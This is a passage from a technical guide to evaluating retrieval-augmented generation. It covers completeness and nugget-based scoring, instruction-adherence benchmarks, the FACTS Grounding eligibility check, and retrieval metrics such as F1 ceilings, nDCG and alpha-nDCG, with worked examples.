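The three shares add up to about 38%, which is consistent with the system's precision of 62.0%, since together they cover all the claims. Self-knowledge, the share of claims that are correct but absent from the chunks, was 1.4%. RAGChecker labels a claim "incorrect" whenever the gold answer does not support it, so a true and useful detail from a relevant document counts as noise if the gold answer omits it.

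### Two measures called completeness

*RAGBench* (Friel, Belyi and Sanyal, 2024) uses "completeness" to mean something else. Its TRACe metrics use no gold answer. GPT-4 reads the question, the retrieved documents and the response, then marks which sentences in the documents are relevant to the question (R) and which the response used (U).

TRACe completeness = length of text in both R and U ÷ length of R

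Completeness here is the share of the relevant retrieved material that the generator used. It counts only retrieved material, so leaving out facts that the retriever missed doesn't lower the score.

Suppose a question requires eight facts, each stated in a separate sentence of equal length in the collection. The retriever finds four of those sentences, and the response uses all four.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
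|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the gold facts | 4 of 8 | 0.5 |
| TRACe completeness | 4 of 4 | 1.0 |

Both numbers are correct, and a report could publish either as "completeness". The first shows that a user who needs eight facts has half of them. The second is useful to a developer deciding whether to replace the generator, because it shows that the generator used all the relevant material in these documents. The gap is smaller for the leave-policy answer. It uses all the relevant material in the three policies, so its TRACe completeness is 1.0, but its coverage of the gold facts is 0.83.

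The nearest equivalent in RAGChecker is context utilization, which also starts from what the retriever found but counts gold claims instead of relevant text. TRACe also has a measure called utilization, but it is the share of all the retrieved text that the response used. If the retriever in the example had returned twenty sentences, and the response had used the four relevant ones and two irrelevant ones, TRACe utilization would be 6/20, or 0.3, and TRACe completeness would still be 1.0.

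Like faithfulness, TRACe completeness can be measured on live traffic. Its weakness is its reliance on relevance labels. Friel and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with their own on 40 examples about a car manual. GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.92 at identifying the text a response had used, but only 0.76 at identifying the relevant text, which is the denominator of the completeness score.

### How finely to split the facts

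Coverage of the gold facts is also hard to measure because no rule defines what counts as one fact. The six facts in the leave-policy answer could as easily be counted as three, by pairing each office with its date, or as twelve, by counting the day, month and year separately. The table gives scores under all three lists for the system's answer and two shorter replies, one with only the three office names and the other with only the Dublin row.

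| Answer | Three pairs | Six facts | Twelve parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's table | 2/3 = 0.67 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 11/12 = 0.92 |
| Three names, no dates | 0/3 = 0 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/12 = 0.25 |
| Dublin row only | 1/3 = 0.33 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 4/12 = 0.33 |

The same answer scores from 0.67 to 0.92 depending on the list of facts. The ranking can also change. The reply with three names scores higher than the Dublin row on the six-fact list but lower on the other two. Pairs suit this question best because a date is useless without its office, but a general rule for splitting answers into "atomic" facts might not produce them.

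Real lists vary in the same way. Pradeep and colleagues print five sample nuggets from each of two lists for the question on the triangular trade, with the verdicts on one answer. GPT-4o's list has one nugget for capturing and selling slaves, and the answer fully supports two of the five sample nuggets. The list that assessors edited has separate nuggets for selling war captives, criminals and debtors. The answer mentions none of these and supports one of the five. People judged the answer against the edited list and the model judged it against the other, so the splitting may not explain the whole difference.

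The 2025 RAG track limited the effect of splitting by grouping nuggets under the topics of the request. A topic counts as covered if the answer fully supports at least one of its nuggets, so dividing one fact into five no longer gives its topic five times the weight. This measure is lenient. If each office were a topic, the leave-policy answer would score 1.0, because the name "Oslo" alone would cover the third topic. In the human scores reported by Upadhyay and colleagues, the best run covered 70% of the topics but 39% of the vital nuggets.

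A longer list isn't always better, because facts that every competent answer contains don't help distinguish between good systems. Dietz, Farzi and colleagues (2026), in *Too Many Questions*, had a language model compare pairs of answers, pick the better one and write questions about what only that answer covered. They allowed 20 questions per topic and compared the resulting rankings with NIST's for three TREC 2025 tracks. No method of writing questions was consistently best. Lists built from comparisons of strong answers did better than those built from random answers, but the strong-answer lists got worse as the limit fell from 20 to 5. Questions that the model wrote from the request alone did surprisingly well on two of the tracks, often with only five questions. Dietz and colleagues suggest that those tracks may be too easy for modern models.

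### Essential facts and trivia

In an unweighted list, a trivial fact counts as much as an essential one. Suppose the leave-policy list also included the manager who signed each policy, which the employee did not ask for. The system's answer names no signatories, so it would contain five of the nine facts. A reply that named the offices and the signatories but gave no dates would contain six, and would rank higher even though it left half the question unanswered.

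Separating vital from okay nuggets solves this by leaving the signatories out of the score, but it also makes the score depend heavily on a few labels. In the triangular-trade example, the answer supports two of the four vital nuggets in GPT-4o's sample and the only vital nugget in the edited one. Its strict vital score is therefore 0.5 on GPT-4o's list and 1.0 on the edited list. With equal weights, the edited list gives the lower score, 0.2 compared with 0.4.

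Short lists of vital nuggets were common in the early tracks. Figures from Lin and Demner-Fushman's *Will pyramids built of nuggets topple over?* (2006) show that 51 of the 189 questions from 2003 to 2005 had only one or two vital nuggets, so recall on those questions could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. They also report that the median score across all systems was zero on many questions.

To fix this, they asked several assessors how important each nugget was and combined the replies into a graded weight. The idea came from summary evaluation. In *The Pyramid Method*, Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown had weighted pieces of content using several human summaries of the same material.

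A simple version weights each fact by the share of assessors who call it vital. If all three assessors call the offices and dates vital, but only one calls the signatories vital, each signatory has a weight of one third and the weights of all the facts add up to seven.

| Answer | Equal weights | Vital facts only | Graded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's table | 5/9 = 0.56 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
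| Offices and signatories, no dates | 6/9 = 0.67 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 4/7 = 0.57 |

Graded weights rank the more useful answer first and still give some credit for the extra facts. TREC adopted them in 2006, and Dang and Lin found that they made the evaluation more stable and better at distinguishing between systems, though they took assessors slightly more time.

AutoNuggetizer uses the two-way split again, but a model now assigns the labels. On the questions that people also judged, GPT-4o labeled 66% to 70% of its nuggets vital, while assessors labeled about 60% of theirs vital.

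### Longer answers

Adding text to an answer can raise its completeness but never lower it, unless the new text contradicts the old. Measuring precision as well would be the natural way to offset this, but Voorhees reported that assessors found it unworkable to count every fact in a response. In her example, an actor "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'", which could be counted as one fact or several.

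She used length instead. Each nugget in the response, vital or not, earns an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. Precision is 1 if the response stays within its allowance, and otherwise

precision = allowance ÷ length

Okay nuggets add to the length allowance but not to recall, so including one of reasonable length neither raises nor lowers a system's score. For "Who is Christopher Reeve?", one response contained two of the three vital nuggets and one okay nugget. Its recall was 2/3 and its allowance was 300 characters. It was about 170 characters long, so its precision was 1.

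The final score combines the two in a version of F1 that treats recall as β times as important as precision:

F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

The pilot used β = 5, which Voorhees calls arbitrary. With that value the Reeve response scores 0.68, and padding lowers a score very little. An answer that contains every vital nugget at five times its allowed length scores higher than a short one that contains half of them.

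| Answer | Recall | Precision | F with β = 5 | F with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete but padded | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Short but half complete | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The value of β also affected the real rankings. In the pilot, a terse system averaging 165 characters per response came fourth with β = 5 and first with lower values. The most verbose system, at about 1,240 characters, fell from sixth place to last when β was lowered.

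The RAG track replaced this formula with its 400-word limit. The limit is easy to enforce and prevents the worst padding, but the nugget score for answers within it is still pure recall, so an answer that covers eight nuggets in 400 words ties with one that covers them in 100. The track separately checks whether each sentence is supported by the document it cites. This check catches unsupported padding but misses irrelevant sentences that have support.

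Language models have since made it practical to count the claims in a response, so evaluators can measure claim precision directly, alongside recall. An experiment by Ru and colleagues shows that measuring completeness alone can miss an increase in unsupported claims. When they changed the generator's prompt to ask for fuller use of the retrieved documents, context utilization rose from 59.2% to 63.7%. Noise sensitivity, the share of claims that came from the documents but lacked support in the gold answer, also rose, from 35.4% to 38.1%.

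That drop in precision may be overstated. RAGChecker has no equivalent of an okay nugget, so if the fuller answers included true details that the gold answer omitted, those details counted as errors too.

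## Instruction adherence: whether the answer follows the rules it was given

The employee in the leave-policy example asked for a table and for citations to the policy documents. The system wrote the table but cited nothing. Instruction adherence measures whether an answer obeys rules like these, and it has two common scores:

per-rule score = rules met ÷ rules given

all-rules score = 1 if the answer meets every rule, otherwise 0

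The leave-policy answer scores 0.5 on the first and 0 on the second. Adding the citations would raise both to 1 even though the Oslo date would still be wrong, because neither score measures factual accuracy. The all-rules score averaged over a test set is the share of answers that break no rule.

### Kinds of rule and how to check them

Most rules concern the form of the answer, its content and scope, its tone, or what to do when evidence is missing or conflicting. The first three examples in the table come from instructions for an IT support agent in *The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026). The last comes from a legal case in the China Mobile benchmark.

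| Kind of rule | Example | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Use at most four sentences and 100 words | Code |
| Content and scope | Help only with the company's IT problems | Judge, or code for keywords |
| Tone | Begin by acknowledging the problem with empathy | Judge |
| Missing or conflicting evidence | If sources conflict, present both and cite them | Judge |

Code costs little to run and gives the same result every time, but it can check only surface features of the text. Some rules need both methods. For example, the IT agent must reply "Sorry, I can't help you with that" to any request outside its scope. A program can find that sentence in the answer, but a judge has to decide whether the request was out of scope. A program can also detect a citation but can't check whether the cited document supports the sentence next to it.

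Judges differ in how they score a conditional rule when its condition doesn't arise. Suppose the employee had also asked the system to point out any disagreement between documents. The retriever missed the amendment to the Oslo policy, so the generator's input contained no disagreement. Miao and colleagues' judge counts an untriggered rule as met, which would raise the per-rule score from 1/2 to 2/3 for the same answer. If the retriever had found the amendment and the answer had stayed the same, the score would have fallen to 1/3. Tripathi and colleagues instead tell their judge to ignore rules that don't apply.

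### FollowRAG and rules that code can check

*Toward General Instruction-Following Alignment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dong, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced FollowRAG, an early benchmark that uses only rules a program can verify. Its questions come from four existing datasets, and GPT-4o worked between one and four rules into each question. The benchmark has about 2,800 test items and 22 types of rule, including limits on the number of words or bullet points, required and banned keywords, JSON output, all-lowercase text and a fixed closing phrase.

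FollowRAG scores correctness separately from adherence. GPT-4o compares each answer with the gold answer and gives it 1, 0.5 or 0. It is told to ignore format, language, case and length, so a correct answer in the wrong format loses marks only for adherence.

One item asks which infamous character became Pope Alexander VI. The answer must be in double quotation marks and use the word "Borgia" fewer than four times. One model correctly answered "Rodrigo Borgia" but left out the quotation marks, while another named an unrelated film. Both scored 0.5 for adherence because they met only the limit on "Borgia". An answer can comply with a ban or an upper limit by default, so a test with many such rules produces high per-rule scores.

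The best model in the experiment was a version of Mistral 7B that the team had trained on examples of rule-following. It met 47.4% of the rules, and 27.1% of its answers met every rule they were given. Dong and colleagues call this "loose" scoring because it strips out opening phrases such as "Sure, here it is:" before checking the rules. Under "strict" scoring, which checks the answer as written, the figures drop to 35.9% and 18.5%. Miao and colleagues instead use "loose" for the share of rules met and "strict" for the share of answers that meet every rule.

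Training can improve correctness while harming adherence. Ordinary training on chat and question-answering data raised the basic Mistral model's correctness score from 29.0 to 58.3, but lowered its per-rule score from 25.8% to 19.3%. Models with only this training followed rules less well when their prompts included one retrieved document, and worse still with ten. All of these models were small even by the standards of 2024, so their absolute scores are weak evidence about current systems.

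### Equal accuracy, unequal adherence

Tripathi and colleagues at Yellow.ai, a chatbot company, tested 13 models on 600 questions from businesses. They counted one model twice, with and without extended reasoning. Each model received a question, some retrieved passages and detailed instructions for one of five roles, such as IT support or teacher support. Claude Sonnet 4 then listed the rules that each answer broke and, in a separate step, labelled the answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention. The table shows five of the models.

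| Model | Violations | Violations per answer | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 660 | 1.10 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 731 | 1.22 | 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 812 | 1.35 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1,077 | 1.80 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,330 | 2.22 | 0.76 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini were equally accurate, but GPT-4.1-mini broke 47% more rules. GPT-4.1-mini was correct more often than o4-mini but also broke more rules. An operator who chose a model by accuracy alone would miss these differences.

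The judge almost certainly did not apply the stated definition of "correct", which requires an answer to be accurate "while following all instructions". If it had, the correctness and adherence columns would partly measure the same thing, and all 1,077 of GPT-4.1-mini's violations would have to be in the 84 answers that were not correct, an average of nearly 13 each. Under the grading prompt in the appendix, the judge checks whether the answer is accurate and supported by the passages, and the prompt does not mention the instructions. Accuracy and adherence are therefore probably more separate in the data than the definition implies.

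A more serious flaw is that Claude Sonnet 4 judged its own answers as well as the other models'. Models tend to rate their own output too highly, so its count of 731 may be too low relative to the others. GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 is easier to trust, because any such bias would have worked against GPT-5.

A raw count of violations is also hard to interpret without the number of rules that applied. An average of 1.1 violations per answer could mean that nearly every answer breaks one rule, or that most answers break none and a few break many. The all-rules score would be very different in each case.

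### Many rules at once

The China Mobile benchmark reports both scores and uses longer lists of rules. Miao and colleagues started with 491 real questions from company logs in fields such as medicine, law, finance and energy. They attached rules to each question and paired the questions with three kinds of poor retrieval, which gave 983 cases:

- 447 with noise, where some documents are on a similar topic but irrelevant
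- 227 with a knowledge gap, where the documents do not contain the answer
- 309 with a factual conflict between documents

The noise came from real searches, but the team constructed about 95% of the gaps and 91% of the conflicts. They tested 13 models, all from 2025.

On the noisy cases, the best model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, met 83.8% of individual rules but met every rule in only 26.8% of its answers. Miao and colleagues call this 57-point difference an "orchestration gap" and conclude that models can follow rules one at a time but fail to combine them.

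Simple multiplication gives another explanation. If a model meets each rule with probability p, and success on one rule has no effect on the others, its chance of meeting all n rules is

all-rules score = pⁿ

With p at 0.838, the chance of meeting every rule falls to 26.8% at between seven and eight rules. The benchmark's appendix gives an average of 8.4 rules per question, and 0.838 to the power 8.4 is 22.7%. The best model therefore met all the rules slightly more often than it would have if its errors were independent. The table shows the same calculation for other models, assuming that the noisy cases average as many rules per question as the whole set.

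| Model | Per-rule score | All-rules score if errors are independent | Actual all-rules score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 83.8 | 22.7 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7 | 22.4 | 26.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.3 | 21.5 | 25.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.1 | 21.1 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.0 | 15.3 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.5 | 9.4 | 12.3 |

The actual score is higher than the calculated one for all 13 models. Some excess is expected, because the number of rules varies and because errors tend to cluster in the harder cases, which leaves more answers with no errors. The gap is therefore not evidence that combining rules is especially difficult.

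The same applies to the claim that orchestration is an "emergent capability" of large models. In the Qwen3 family, the all-rules score rose from 12.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model to 26.8% for the largest. Multiplying the per-rule scores across eight rules would by itself produce a rise from 9.4% to 22.7%, because a modest improvement on each rule compounds.

This calculation does not show whether combining rules makes each one harder to follow, because Miao and colleagues measured the per-rule score with all the rules present. Testing that would require giving a model the same rule alone and alongside others. Dong and colleagues compared prompts with one, two and three rules and found that scores fell as rules were added. But the figure they cite for three rules is an all-rules score, which would fall even if the model followed each rule just as reliably.

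Even if the gap is mostly arithmetic, it matters to an operator whose answers have to follow every rule. With 8.4 independent rules, a model would have to follow each one 98.8% of the time to follow all of them in 90% of its answers.

All-rules scores from different benchmarks are not comparable unless the number of rules is similar. The small Mistral model scored 27.1% on FollowRAG, which has only about 2.2 rules per question, and it met fewer than half of those rules. Its score therefore doesn't show that it follows rules as well as Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which scored 26.8% on a different benchmark.

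A per-rule average can also hide weakness on the rules that matter most. In the China Mobile set, 53% of the rules concern form, content and style, and 29% concern evidence. Qwen3-30B-Instruct met 81.5% of the form, content and style rules but only 68.9% of the evidence rules. Extended reasoning helped most with evidence, where Qwen3-235B-Thinking beat the version without it by 6.2 points, compared with 2.6 points on form, content and style.

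### Missing and conflicting evidence

The other two kinds of case test what a model does when the documents cannot settle the question. In the knowledge-gap cases, the correct response is that the question cannot be answered from the documents. Claude Opus 4.5 gave this response most often, in 42.7% of cases, and Qwen3-30B-Instruct least often, in 6.6%. In the conflict cases, the answer must explicitly identify the contradiction. DeepSeek-R1 did this most often, in 44.3% of cases, and GPT-4.1 least often, in 18.5%.

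Models that are good at declining are not always good at recognising conflicts. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best of the 13 models at declining but ranked tenth at recognising conflicts, with only 26.9% recognised. A system also cannot do well on both by always declining, because a reply that only calls the information insufficient passes a gap case but fails a conflict case. The judge's verdicts on conflicts matched human labels in 91% of a small sample.

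Some of these failures did not breach an instruction, because the case had no rule about what to do. Miao and colleagues compared cases with and without an explicit rule for the problem. About 70% of the gap cases and 37% of the conflict cases had one. All 13 models recognised significantly more conflicts when there was a rule, but only two declined significantly more often. The researchers did not assign the rules at random, so the questions themselves may explain part of the difference. The result is still plausible, because two contradictory statements are visible in the prompt, whereas a model can recognise a gap only by judging that nothing it has read is sufficient.

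A model can follow the visible rules but miss the important one, as in one legal case. A person detained for five days for a minor theft asks whether an administrative review could reduce the penalty. The case includes 20 documents and 12 rules, but the documents do not include the law on administrative review. Qwen3-235B-Instruct wrote a well-formatted answer that cited two laws, one of which applies to court cases, not administrative reviews. The version with extended reasoning replied only that it could not directly answer from the existing materials, as the rule for missing information required.

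Miao and colleagues give the refusal full marks on all 12 rules, although two of those rules require a numbered list and citations to at least two laws, and the refusal has neither. The verdict is sensible, because a list of irrelevant laws would not help anyone, but it depends on an unstated assumption that the rule for gaps overrides the others. A program that checked each rule literally would have given the refusal an all-rules score of 0.

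### When obeying a rule lowers another score

Refusing a question as instructed can also lower a system's correctness score. The IT agent in the Yellow.ai test has to decline questions about cooking, but the judge labels these refusals abstentions, which do not count towards the share of correct answers. The same label covers needless refusals. Tripathi and colleagues found that o4-mini, which abstained on 16% of questions, often did so when it could have answered. An evaluator therefore needs to know which questions the system should decline before judging whether a high abstention rate is a strength or a fault.

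The fault may also lie with the retriever. Suppose the leave-policy instructions said to write "not found" for any date missing from the documents, and the retriever found no policy for Oslo. A generator that wrote "not found" would follow its instructions, but the answer would lack the Oslo date and lose marks for completeness. Penalising the generator for the missing date would encourage guessing.

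Length limits have a similar effect. If a limit leaves room for only four of six required facts, completeness cannot exceed 4/6, or 0.67. Miao and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting the facts. Their judge extracts claims from the documents and sorts them into core claims, which answer the question directly, and supplementary claims, such as exceptions and deadlines.

answer coverage = 0.7 × share of core claims included + 0.3 × share of supplementary claims included

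A short answer with every core claim and no supplementary ones scores 0.7. It would score lower on an unweighted list with many supplementary claims, but it still loses 0.3 for obeying the length limit. An evaluator can avoid this penalty by requiring only facts that fit within the limit, or by comparing systems that work under the same limit.

Some instructions contradict each other, so a model cannot follow them all. In the Yellow.ai test, a shared prompt added to each role requires the reply "I am sorry I cannot answer your query with my current capability" to questions outside the agent's scope. The IT agent's instructions require a different sentence, so a model that uses either one breaks the other rule. Miao and colleagues used a language model to check for such contradictions when they combined their rules, and Dong and colleagues also screened for them.

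### The eligibility check in FACTS Grounding

Some benchmarks count an answer towards another score only if it first passes a simpler adherence check. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark of 1,719 prompts, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that needs a long answer. Its main score is the share of answers in which every claim is grounded in the prompt. As with faithfulness, an answer can score perfectly while saying very little. For example, a system asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter could reply, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue."

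To close this loophole, three judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) check whether each answer addresses the request. They compare the answer with a baseline answer and rate it as having no, minor or major issues. An answer is ineligible only if all three find major issues, and it then counts as inaccurate even if every claim has support.

| Model | Before the check | After the check |
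|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6 | 83.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| o1-preview | 62.1 | 61.7 |

The average scores of the nine models fell by 0.4 to 2.9 points. The top two swapped places, but the difference between them was within the margin of error both before and after.

The check is weak, so its small effect does not show that unhelpful answers were rare. On 450 test answers with human labels, the individual judges were right 67% to 70% of the time. The published error rates imply that two-thirds of those answers had the same label, so a judge that gave every answer the more common label would have been right 67% of the time. If the rarer label was "ineligible", as the small effect on the scores suggests, each judge missed 63% to 81% of the ineligible answers. Even more get through because all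 three judges must agree to reject an answer. Jacovi and colleagues chose this rule so that the benchmark would mainly measure grounding and remove only the worst answers.

The check also misses many of the rules, because the judges see the user's request but not the system instruction that contains them. In one prompt, the user asks which famous economists a document mentions, while the system instruction requires headed sections with exactly three bullet points in each. A plain list of names could pass the check without following that format. Eligibility is therefore closer to a minimum standard of helpfulness than to the per-rule and all-rules scores.

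Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe a second version that keeps the check and the prompts but replaces the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score, 74.2, compared with 83.6 for the leader in the first version. Because the judges and the grading prompt changed, the lower score is not evidence that newer models are worse at keeping to a document.

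## Retrieval precision, recall and F1 against labelled documents

The leave-policy answer gave the wrong Oslo date because the retriever missed the amendment. Evaluators measure retrieval on its own by comparing the retrieved documents with the gold documents.

### Scoring a set of documents

The formulas for document precision, recall and F1 use only three numbers: k, the number of documents the retriever returned; g, the number of gold documents for the question; and h, the number of returned documents that are gold.

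precision@k = h ÷ k

recall@k = h ÷ g

F1@k = 2h ÷ (k + g)

The last formula is the usual F1, simplified. *How Important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* (Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya, 2025) gives a weighted version, h ÷ (αk + (1 − α)g), which equals F1 when α is 0.5 and gets closer to recall as α falls.

In the leave-policy example, the retriever returned five documents, including three of the four gold ones. Precision@5 is 3/5 (0.60), recall@5 is 3/4 (0.75), and F1@5 is 6/9 (0.67).

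If the retriever had instead found the amendment and missed the original Oslo policy, the answer would probably have been right, but precision, recall and F1 would not have changed.

### The ceiling on F1@k

Many test questions have only one gold document. For these questions, h is either 0 or 1, so F1@k is either 0 or 2/(k + 1), and even a perfect retriever cannot score above 2/(k + 1).

| k | Highest possible F1@k with one gold document |
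|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.10 |

For a test set made up of such questions, the average is

average F1@k = recall@k × 2 ÷ (k + 1)

Suppose a retriever finds the single gold document among its first five results for 70% of questions and among its first ten for 80%. Its F1@5 is 0.23 and its F1@10 is 0.15. F1 falls even though the retriever finds the gold document more often, because F1@k here equals recall times 2/(k + 1), and that factor shrinks faster than recall grows. A fall in F1 as k increases is therefore not evidence about the retriever's quality. At any single k, F1 also ranks retrievers in the same order as recall, so reporting F1 alongside recall adds no information.

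### Questions with different numbers of gold documents

With g gold documents, a perfect retriever finds either all of them or as many as fit in k places, so the ceiling is

highest possible F1@k = 2 × (the smaller of k and g) ÷ (k + g)

The ceiling varies widely within a benchmark. The table applies the formula to the 470 questions in Sun and colleagues' set that have gold documents.

| Question type | Questions | Gold documents | Highest possible F1@10 |
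|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, semantic, single-document reasoning, miscellaneous | 360 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Constrained (qualifiers rule out similar documents) | 30 | 1 to 2 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Conflicting information | 20 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Project-related | 40 | 2 to 9 | 0.33 to 0.95 |
| Completeness (needs every relevant document) | 20 | 2 to 10 | 0.33 to 1.00 |

A retriever can therefore have a higher F1 on questions where it finds a smaller share of the gold documents. Keyword search found the gold document for 78% of the basic questions but only 47% of the gold documents for the completeness questions. Its F1@10 would be about 0.14 on the basic questions and roughly 0.35 on the completeness questions.

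*Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) describes the same problem in real workloads, where the number of highly useful passages varies between questions by orders of magnitude. It divides each question's score by the best score achievable from the available passages. If F1 is divided by its ceiling in the same way, the result is h/g, which is recall, whenever k is at least g. In the leave-policy example, the ceiling is 8/9, and 0.67 divided by 0.89 is 0.75.

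The problem disappears when k equals g, because precision, recall and F1 are then equal. *Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity* (2026) uses the LIMIT dataset, in which every query has exactly two relevant documents, and reports recall@2 as its main score. R-precision, an older measure, handles test sets where the number of relevant documents varies by setting k equal to g for each query.

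### When the system chooses how many documents to return

When a system determines how many documents to return, F1 measures whether it stops at a sensible point, which recall does not. However, F1 can reward stopping too early.

Suppose every question has one gold document. One system always returns ten documents, including the gold one, so its mean F1 is 0.18. Another returns two documents and finds the gold one for only 30% of questions, so its mean F1 is 0.30 × 0.67, or 0.20. The second system scores higher although it misses the gold document for 70% of questions.

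Adding a document raises the expected F1 only if its chance of being a gold document is more than half the current F1, as with guesses under the F1 score for attempted answers. In the leave-policy example, a sixth document would need a better than one-in-three chance. A system tuned for F1 would therefore leave out a document with a 25% chance of being the amendment. If an irrelevant document only adds a little text to the generator's input, but a missing amendment produces a false date, the operator should give recall more weight than precision.

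Counting chunks also distorts F1. *SpectRAG* (2026) describes a retriever that fills a budget of about 12,000 tokens with chunks, typically 10 to 15. If it found three of four gold chunks, F1 would be 0.43 with ten chunks and 0.32 with fifteen, even if the generator read the same amount of text in both cases.

### Order and importance

The survey *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) classifies precision, recall and F1 as "non-rank-based" because they do not depend on where a document appears in the retrieved list. They also weight every gold document equally.

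Normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) takes both into account. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated Gain-Based Indicators of IR Performance*, give each document a relevance grade, such as 0 to 3, and reduce its value the further down the list it appears. In the common version of the formula,

DCG@k = the sum, over ranks 1 to k, of grade ÷ log₂(1 + rank)

nDCG@k = DCG@k ÷ DCG@k of the best possible list

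The first five documents have weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. The original version divides by the logarithm of the rank itself and does not discount the top document, so its scores differ slightly.

Suppose an assessor gives a grade of 3 to the Dublin policy, the Lisbon policy and the amendment, and a grade of 1 to the original Oslo policy because its date is outdated. The table compares three searches that each return three gold documents and two irrelevant ones.

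| Documents returned, in order | F1@5 | nDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin, Lisbon, original Oslo policy, two irrelevant | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Dublin, Lisbon, amendment, two irrelevant | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Two irrelevant, Dublin, Lisbon, amendment | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The grades distinguish the search that missed the amendment from the one that missed the outdated policy. The third row lists the same documents as the second but scores much lower because of their order.

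Whether order should matter that much is disputed. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues argue in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* that nDCG's discount models a person whose attention fades while reading down a list, whereas a language model processes all the retrieved documents together. They also point out that related but irrelevant documents can make the answer worse. Irrelevant documents lower nDCG only by pushing relevant ones down. The search in the second row would still score 0.94 if it had returned only its three gold documents.

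Järvelin and Kekäläinen build the "best possible list" from all the relevant documents in the collection, so a missed document lowers the score. Schwartz and colleagues describe nDCG as not using the total number of relevant documents, which is true only if the evaluator builds the best possible list from what the retriever returned. The first search in the table would then score a perfect 1.0 despite missing the amendment.

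### Repeated documents

Company files and the web both contain many duplicates. *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Clarke, Kolla and colleagues, 2008) cites a finding that more than 17% of the pages in a large collection of US government websites were essentially duplicates. Retrievers also tend to return several passages from one source. *SpectraQuery* (2026), which describes an assistant for battery scientists, reports that for many of its 30 test questions, the top three passages all came from the same paper.

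Zhai, Cohen and Lafferty (2003), in *Beyond Independent Relevance*, define subtopic recall as the share of a question's subtopics that the first k documents cover. A duplicate document doesn't increase it. Subtopic precision is the length of the shortest list that could reach a given subtopic recall, divided by the length the system needs to reach it. If three documents could cover every subtopic but a system needs six, its subtopic precision is 0.5.

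Subtopic recall gives no credit for repetition. Clarke and colleagues' alpha-nDCG gives partial credit by applying the nDCG formula to nuggets and multiplying a nugget's value by 1 − α each time it reappears.

value of a document = the sum, over its nuggets, of (1 − α)^(number of earlier documents with that nugget)

The measure gives partial credit for a repeated fact because assessors make mistakes. If the first document doesn't contain the fact, a second one that does is still useful. When α is 0, the measure doesn't penalize repetition and becomes ordinary nDCG, with the number of nuggets in a document as its grade.

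Suppose the collection has three copies of the Dublin policy, one Lisbon policy and one up-to-date Oslo policy, all five labelled relevant. Each office is one subtopic and one nugget, and α is 0.5.

| First three documents | F1@3 | nDCG@3 | Subtopic recall@3 | Alpha-nDCG@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin, Dublin, Dublin | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Dublin, Lisbon, Oslo | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

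The choice of measure can decide whether a search technique appears to work. Clarke and colleagues tested pseudo-relevance feedback, which adds words from the top results to the query and searches again. They used 75 topics from a TREC question answering track, with about 17 nuggets each. Feedback improved ordinary nDCG, in most cases significantly. With α at 0.5 it made no measurable difference, and at higher values it scored slightly but not significantly worse than the plain search, probably because feedback finds more documents like the ones already at the top.

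None of these measures detects conflicts between documents. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) lists conflict, redundancy and complementarity among the relations that evaluators miss when they score documents one at a time. If the retriever returned both the Oslo policy and its amendment, recall would be perfect, but the generator would still have to determine which date was current.

### Finding every gold document

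Despite a recall of 0.75, the retrieved documents could not support a correct leave-policy answer. In *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026) use an all-or-nothing test that gives a question 1 if the retriever found every gold source and 0 otherwise. They call the average "completeness", although it measures retrieval, not the answer. Their "recall@k" is also unusual, since it counts a question as a success if the retriever found at least one gold source.

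| Measure | Leave-policy example |
|---|---|
| At least one gold document found | 1 |
| Share of gold documents found | 0.75 |
| Every gold document found | 0 |

On 50 questions from HotpotQA, a Wikipedia-based dataset, that required following a link from one article to another, the basic retriever found both gold sources for only 11 (22%). The four generators answered correctly 98% of the time when both sources were present and 35% of the time otherwise, although the 98% is based on only those 11 questions.

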